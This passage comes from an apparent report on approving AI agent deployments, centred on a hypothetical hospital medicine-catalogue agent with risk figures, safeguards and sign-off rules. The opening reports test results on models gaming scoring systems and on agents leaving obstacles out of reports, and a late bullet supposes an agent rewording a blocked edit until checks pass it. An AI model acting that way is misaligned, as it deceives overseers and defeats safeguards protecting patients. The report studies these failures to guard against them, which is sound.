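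Some independent evidence favours GPT-6.2 Astra. The testing company Gray Swan measured how often models exploit gaps in a scoring system to get a high score without doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports a rate of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra over 25 scenarios, the lowest of any model tested. The highest was 62.8%, for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. This result and the one about leaving an obstacle out of a report can both be right, because they concern different faults.

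A firm that already uses GPT-6 Astra should therefore treat the newer version as a new agent. If its safeguards depend on the agent reporting its own problems, the firm should plant obstacles in a test and count how many the new version reports.

### The possible outcomes

The tests can lead to four decisions:

| Decision | When it fits | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The agent passes every limit, the evidence puts the risk below break-even, and no alternative is better | The residual risk, the largest possible loss and an expiry date |
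| Narrow | One task or permission accounts for most of the risk | What the deployer removed, and a new estimate of both risk and benefit |
| Delay | A particular test could change the answer | The test, the result required, who pays for it and by when |
| Reject | The agent fails an exclusion, a law or a limit, or no affordable evidence could show that the risk is low enough | The reason, and what would have to change |

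The water company should limit its deployment to the pumps, and only if a tester confirms that the agent has no path to the treatment plant. The bank should delay its deployment.

A delay needs a named test and a deadline. Otherwise the agent may stay connected "for evaluation" and gradually become part of normal operations without approval. During the delay, the agent should have only the access the test requires.

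Narrowing the deployment can also go wrong if the deployer keeps removing access until the risk estimate is acceptable but never recalculates the benefit. If an agent can only draft orders and a clerk checks every line, using the agent could cost more than having the clerk do the work alone.

### Who should sign

Whoever signs should be accountable for the loss and have the power to refuse. At the wholesaler, that is the owner. The board should sign if the loss could close a large company or kill members of the public, which is consistent with the US practices' requirement that senior leadership be satisfied with the risk. The project's sponsor should not sign alone, because a refusal would usually count as the sponsor's failure.

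Whoever runs the systems at risk should also sign. The manager of the treatment plant knows what a bad dose would do and would have to deal with the consequences. If that manager objects, the record should include the objection and the reason for overruling it.

The document should state the risk in plain words, such as "This agent can place $60,000 of unwanted orders a day, and we may not notice until the next morning," because nobody can accept a risk they have not understood. Signing under a label like "residual risk: medium" commits nobody to anything. The document should also give the range for the probability, the break-even figure, the best alternative and the weakest piece of evidence.

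### What reopens the decision

An approval covers the agent as the organisation assessed it. These changes should send it back:

- The supplier changes the model, or someone rewrites the instructions.
- The agent gains a tool, a credential or a source of data.
- The workload grows. If the risk rises with the number of actions, tripling the work would take a yearly probability of 0.2% to about 0.6%, past the water company's break-even point.
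- Other systems or agents start to rely on its output.
- A safeguard fails a test, or the person who operated it leaves.
- The organisation, or another user of the same model, has an incident or a near-miss.
- A new legal duty takes effect, such as the EU's in December 2027.
- The benefit shrinks, or ordinary software becomes able to do the job.

Small changes can add up without any of them seeming to justify a review. Ten additions that each raise the yearly probability by 0.04 percentage points would take it from 0.2% to 0.6%. The reviewer should therefore compare the agent with the version the signatory approved, not with last month's.

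An expiry date on the approval leads to a review even when nobody has reported a change. If the approval lapses after a year and the agent loses its access unless someone renews it, the people who want to keep the agent have a reason to produce evidence that supports renewal.

A rejection can also be reconsidered. If the water company later fitted a mechanical valve that kept the disinfectant above a safe minimum regardless of the software's commands, and a test of the valve showed that the £400 million scenario could no longer happen, the agent would warrant a new assessment.

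## A worked assessment: an agent that manages hospital medicine stock

A hypothetical group of six British hospitals is considering an AI agent to manage its medicine stock. Every figure about the group is invented, including the savings, the failure rates and the cost of a failure. The assessment uses real hospital incidents only to check whether the losses are plausible.

The agent would read stock levels, edit the item catalogue and place orders. It would run 40,000 times a year, or about 110 times a day, and save £1.2 million a year. The group has no rule against such an agent, and its lawyers have found no legal duty that deploying it would breach.

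Before anyone estimates a risk, the board writes down how it will decide. It will reject any option that puts patients at too much risk, whatever it saves. Because a mistake could hurt people, any other option must have a positive net benefit at the highest failure rate consistent with the test results. If more than one option passes, the board will choose the one with the greatest net benefit at that rate.

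### What the catalogue controls

The catalogue has an entry for each medicine, with its name, strength, pack size, reorder level and product code. Three other systems copy these entries:

- Dispensing cabinets on the wards unlock a drawer when a nurse selects a medicine. Such cabinets are not yet widespread in the UK, according to *Qualitative analysis to explore the barriers and facilitators*, but more hospitals are likely to adopt them.
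- Ward supply software makes up each ward's daily delivery.
- The main supplier's ordering agent, an AI agent in another company, uses the codes and pack sizes to process orders.

The agent's list of permissions has one line about the catalogue, "edit entries". Its effective permissions are much broader. By editing entries, it can change what the supplier ships, what the wards receive and, without a login for the cabinets, which drawer opens on any ward in six hospitals.

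The catalogue keeps its previous version, so staff can reverse an edit in minutes, but this does not undo a dose that a nurse has already given or bring back a lorry that has already left.

### The scenario

The supplier renumbers its products. The agent matches the old codes to the new ones but misaligns the two lists partway down, so several hundred entries get the code of the next product. A nurse who selects one medicine may then get another, or the same medicine in a different strength.

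| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Malfunction: the agent mismatches product codes |
| Action | It saves a wrong bulk edit |
| Authority used | Write access to every catalogue entry |
| First system affected | The catalogue |
| Later systems | Cabinets and ward supply in all six hospitals, and the supplier's ordering agent |
| Loss | Pharmacists close the cabinets and supply the wards by hand, the hospitals postpone operations, and a patient could die from a wrong dose |
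| Time available | None: the cabinets copy the edit in 15 minutes, and staff notice after 40 |
| Evidence | A harmless test edit reached a cabinet in 15 minutes. The 40 minutes come from one unannounced exercise |

Staff notice the error 25 minutes too late to keep it out of the cabinets, so the assessor does not count their vigilance as a safeguard. Nurses may not catch the error at the drawer either. The pharmacists Jelincic and Greenall explain that people who take an item from its familiar place in a secure cabinet tend to see what they expect, or do not look at all.

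### Are the losses plausible?

The assessor puts the cost of one cascade at £5 million and the chance that it kills a patient at 2%.

The closest real case did not involve AI. *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024), by the US Department of Veterans Affairs' Office of Inspector General (VA OIG), describes what happened after the department moved five of its sites to a new record system. When one of those sites prescribed a medicine, the new system sent the medicine's identifying number to a shared database, and sites still on the old system relied on that number to check for allergies and dangerous combinations. A coding error corrupted the numbers for medicines sent by mail order, so the checks stopped working properly.

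The error went unnoticed for more than two years. Staff found it on 31 March 2023 and the software company fixed it within a week, but the wrong entries, which covered about 120,000 patients, stayed in the database. About 67,000 of these patients had also received prescriptions at sites on the old system, and the department did not know whether any had been harmed. It chose to let the remaining wrong prescriptions expire, which would take until April 2024. In February 2025, VA OIG closed its recommendation to correct the data.

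The original tests had checked that data reached the database, but not that it was accurate when the other sites used it. The hospital group's testers should therefore check both the catalogue and a cabinet's display after an edit.

This case makes it believable that a wrong identifier could spread, but it includes no cost figure. Guy's and St Thomas' (2023), a London hospital trust, published a review of its IT outage during the July 2022 heatwave. The trust lost 371 IT systems, including electronic prescribing for ten days, and planned surgical admissions fell to 71% of their usual level. It spent £1.4 million on unplanned technology services, not counting staff time and lost work.

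The June 2024 ransomware attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals, cost far more. The company lost an estimated £32.7 million, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience* (2025). The attack also delayed more than 11,000 appointments. NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident* dates the full recovery to December, six months later. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports that hospital downtime after a successful attack lasts more than 24 days and costs $10 million on average.

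Attackers try to make recovery difficult, so these two figures are probably too high for an honest mistake that staff can reverse. The CrowdStrike update of July 2024 is a better match because one faulty change reached many hospitals at once. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. Where their data included recovery times for individual hospitals, about 58% recovered within six hours and 8% took more than 48. They measured disruption from outside the hospitals, by checking which internet services responded, so the figures are weak evidence about patient care.

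Closing the cabinets would also cause some harm. When a critical care system failed at King's College Hospital in London, staff moved patients to paper charts. *A review of prescribing & administration errors* (Mehta, Sloss and colleagues, 2019) compared the charts of 47 patients with their electronic prescriptions and found 26 medication errors and one missing allergy record.

So £5 million is a defensible guess, but a loss of £1 million or £10 million would not be surprising.

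### How often it would happen

The assessor's central estimate, which rests on judgement, is two wrong bulk edits a year, or one in 20,000 runs. The group has run the agent 6,000 times in a test copy without a wrong bulk edit, but by the 3/n rule the true rate could still be as high as 0.05%, or 20 a year.

Even at a rate of five a year, there would be a 47% chance of seeing no failures in 6,000 runs. The assessor therefore uses both figures, 2 and 20, in the rest of the calculation.

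Two checks run on each edit before it reaches the cabinets. A program compares the edit with the supplier's product file, and an AI model from a different developer reads it and flags anything odd. Each check misses 10% of wrong bulk edits. If their misses were independent, 1% of wrong bulk edits would get past both.

But the AI model also consults the supplier's product file, and if that file is wrong, both checks will approve the error. The assessor assumes that 30% of each check's misses have a shared cause. The common-cause formula then gives

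0.3 × 0.1 + (0.7 × 0.1)² = 0.0349, or about 3.5%

Guy's and St Thomas' had a similar weakness. Its two data centres were each other's backup, and both overheated on the same afternoon. The trust's review concluded that this was foreseeable, since the two sites are close together.

| | Central estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong bulk edits a year | 2 | 20 |
| Cascades a year | 0.07 | 0.70 |
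| Expected loss a year | £0.35 million | £3.5 million |

The central estimate means one cascade in about 14 years. The upper bound means two every three years.

### Patient deaths

The six hospitals treat 100,000 patients a year. At the upper bound, each patient's yearly risk of death from a cascade is

0.70 × 2% ÷ 100,000 = 1.4 in 10 million

That is a seventh of the one-in-a-million risk that the Health and Safety Executive regards as broadly acceptable, so the agent passes. The central estimate is ten times lower still.

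Two assumptions behind this result are questionable. The first is the 2% chance that a cascade causes a death. Guy's and St Thomas' found one case of moderate harm and nothing worse. In the Synnovis attack, a long wait for a blood test was one of several factors in a patient's death, according to the hospital statement in Digital Health's *Patient death linked to cyber attack on NHS pathology provider*. Two incidents of a different kind cannot establish a probability. But the agent's risk would stay below one in a million unless that chance exceeded 14%, so the 2% could be badly wrong without changing the result.

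The other is the even spread of risk over 100,000 people. Intensive care patients receive more medicines, and stronger ones. If all the risk fell on 1,000 of them, each would face a risk of 14 in a million, which is tolerable only if the group has reduced it as far as reasonably practicable. The assessor therefore recommends removing the agent's write access to the entries for insulin, opioids and other medicines that can kill in a single wrong dose, and having a pharmacist edit those entries by hand.

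### Comparing the options

The group could give the agent full write access to the rest of the catalogue, or let it draft edits that enter the catalogue only after a pharmacist approves them. Drafting saves less, £0.8 million a year, because it takes up pharmacists' time. The assessor assumes that the pharmacist misses 10% of wrong bulk edits, so drafting would lead to a tenth as many cascades as full write access.

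| Option | Yearly benefit | Net benefit, central estimate | Net benefit, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full write access | £1.2m | +£0.85m | −£2.3m |
| Drafts only | £0.8m | +£0.77m | +£0.45m |

Full access is better by about £86,000 a year on the central estimate, but worse by £2.7 million at the upper bound. An assessor who reported only central estimates would have recommended full access for a gain smaller than the uncertainty in almost any figure in the calculation.

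Full access fails the board's rule because it loses money at the upper bound, so the board rejects it and approves the agent that only drafts.

### How many clean runs full access would need

The agent's sponsor will probably ask how much more testing would reverse the decision. Full access earns £0.4 million a year more than drafting and causes nine-tenths of its cascades in addition. With T wrong bulk edits a year, the two options are equal when

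£0.4m = 0.9 × T × 0.0349 × £5m

which gives T ≈ 2.5. After n clean runs, the upper bound on T is 40,000 × 3/n, so n has to be about 47,000. That is 14 months of work at the planned rate. Beating the present arrangement would take only about 17,500.

The group might also complete all 47,000 runs and learn that the agent isn't good enough. If the central estimate of one error in 20,000 runs is correct, the chance of completing them without an error is less than 10%. The agent is likely to pass this test for full access only if it makes errors much less often than the assessor believes.

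Limiting the damage would work better. The catalogue could release each edit to one hospital and hold it back from the other five, and from the supplier's agent, until the next day. If staff caught every bad edit at the first hospital and the loss fell to a sixth, or about £830,000, full access would need only about 7,900 clean runs to match drafting, and the group already has 6,000. Staged release would also raise the net benefit of drafting at the upper bound from £0.45 million to £0.74 million, so the board should ask for it now, whatever it later decides about full access. The hospitals would have to accept slower corrections, except for urgent recalls.

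### What changes the answer

The next table varies three inputs one at a time: the loss, the share of failures that the two checks have in common, and the pharmacist's attention. All results are for the upper bound.

| Assumption | Full write access | Drafts only | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | −£2.3m | +£0.45m | Drafts |
| Loss of £1.4m | +£0.2m | +£0.70m | Drafts |
| Loss of £10m | −£5.8m | +£0.10m | Drafts |
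| Loss of £32.7m | −£21.6m | −£1.48m | Neither |
| No shared failures | +£0.2m | +£0.70m | Drafts |
| 50% shared | −£4.1m | +£0.28m | Drafts |
| 100% shared | −£8.8m | −£0.20m | Neither |
| Pharmacist misses 5% | −£2.3m | +£0.63m | Drafts |
| Pharmacist misses 30% | −£2.3m | −£0.25m | Neither |

Full access never comes first. It would do so only if a cascade cost less than about £640,000. The real doubt is whether the group should use the agent for catalogue edits at all, and drafting stops being worthwhile at any one of these points:

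- a loss above £11.5 million
- more than 80% of failures shared
- a pharmacist who misses more than 23% of wrong edits.

The shared-failure share affects the decision least. The assessor's 30% is a guess, but it would have to be far off to change the decision, so refining it isn't worth the time. The loss could plausibly exceed £11.5 million if recovery took months, as it did at Synnovis.

#### The pharmacist's attention

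The third threshold is the most worrying because it is close to what researchers have measured. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, had 30 pharmacists compare pictures of dispensed pills with reference images. Without AI, they accepted 18.8% of the wrong pills. When an AI system wrongly approved the pills and did not show its confidence, they accepted 23.3%. When it showed its confidence, they accepted 16.7%.

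At 18.8%, drafting would still earn £0.14 million at the upper bound. At 23.3%, it would lose about £13,000, which is too small to distinguish from zero in an estimate like this.

The trial doesn't establish whether the hospital group is above or below the threshold. Each pharmacist saw only two wrong pills that the AI had approved, so 23.3% is seven mistakes in 30 decisions and 16.7% is five. If the 30 decisions were independent, the 95% confidence interval around 23.3% would run from about 10% to 42%. Comparing pictures of pills is also a different task from reading a list of product codes.

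The hospital's task may well be harder. In the trial, the AI gave bad advice 21% of the time, so the pharmacists had good reason to stay alert. A hospital pharmacist, though, might approve sound drafts for months before a wrong bulk edit appeared. The US veterans' sites faced the same difficulty when they replaced their faulty automatic checks with manual ones, and VA OIG doubted that staff could stay vigilant enough over time.

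Nobody has found a reliable remedy. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that people missed prescribing errors that the software had not flagged, and noted that remedies tested by then had achieved little. The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to make the pharmacist decide before seeing the AI's advice. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which physicians did better when they decided first and another in which veterinary radiologists did worse. Its own experiment with 50 pharmacists measured trust, so it does not settle whether deciding first helps.

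The group can test its own pharmacists much more easily than it can test the agent. It could slip 60 wrong edits into their ordinary work over several months, while blocking those edits from the live catalogue. If the pharmacists missed no more than seven, the group could be about 95% confident that they miss fewer than 23% of such edits. The board should make its approval conditional on this result and keep the agent in a test copy until then.

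#### Two assumptions wrong at once

Changing one figure at a time can make a decision look safer than it is. Drafting still passes if the loss is £10 million or if the pharmacist misses 18.8% of wrong edits, but if both are true, it loses about £0.5 million a year at the upper bound. Neither assumption is far-fetched. This is another reason to stage the release of edits, which would cut the loss enough that the pharmacist's attention would matter much less.

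### What a reviewer should challenge

A reviewer has limited time, and some of these figures matter far more than others. The most productive challenges would probably be these:

- **The upper bound covers only one figure.** The assessor used a cautious value for the frequency of wrong edits and best guesses for everything else. The true result could be worse than −£2.3 million or +£0.45 million.
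- **The 40 minutes apply only to obvious errors.** Staff notice quickly when cabinets refuse to open. If 20 entries had a plausible wrong strength, the error could last for weeks, as the American one lasted for years. This needs its own scenario, with a smaller edit and a much longer delay.
- **The pharmacist may share the checks' blind spot.** "A tenth as many cascades" holds only if the pharmacist catches nine in ten of the edits that both checks would pass. An edit that matches a faulty supplier file will look right to a person who consults the same file. The 60 planted edits should therefore all be ones that the checks approve.
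- **The pharmacist's time may not exist.** If every run produced a draft, two minutes on each would take more than three and a half hours a day. The reviewer should ask whose hours these are and whether the £0.8 million already allows for them.
- **One edit might kill many people.** The guideline for accidents with 50 or more deaths is one in 5,000 years. At the upper bound, full access would meet it only if fewer than one cascade in about 3,500 were that bad, and drafting only if fewer than one in 350 were. No test can show this, so the argument depends on keeping the most dangerous medicines out of the agent's reach.
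- **The agent still places orders.** Drafting protects the catalogue only. In *Exploring the Benefits, Barriers and Improvement Opportunities in Implementing Automated Dispensing Cabinets*, a participant recalled that a connected system had stopped recording refills, so staff stopped refilling. An agent with the same faulty data might keep ordering. The group needs a cap on orders and a separate estimate for this loss.
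- **Other scenarios have to fit in the same budget.** At the upper bound, drafting leaves £0.45 million a year to pay for every failure that this calculation omits, including a misaligned agent that rewords a blocked edit until both checks pass it.
- **Nobody has priced ordinary software.** A conventional import program might update product codes perfectly well. If it saved £0.5 million a year with almost no risk, it would beat drafting at the upper bound.

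The accuracy of the 15-minute figure matters less, because staff need 40 minutes to notice the error. *Implementation of an Automated Dispensing Cabinet System* reports that information usually passed from a hospital's system to its cabinets within three minutes, so the real delay could be shorter, but either delay is too short for staff to notice the error in time.
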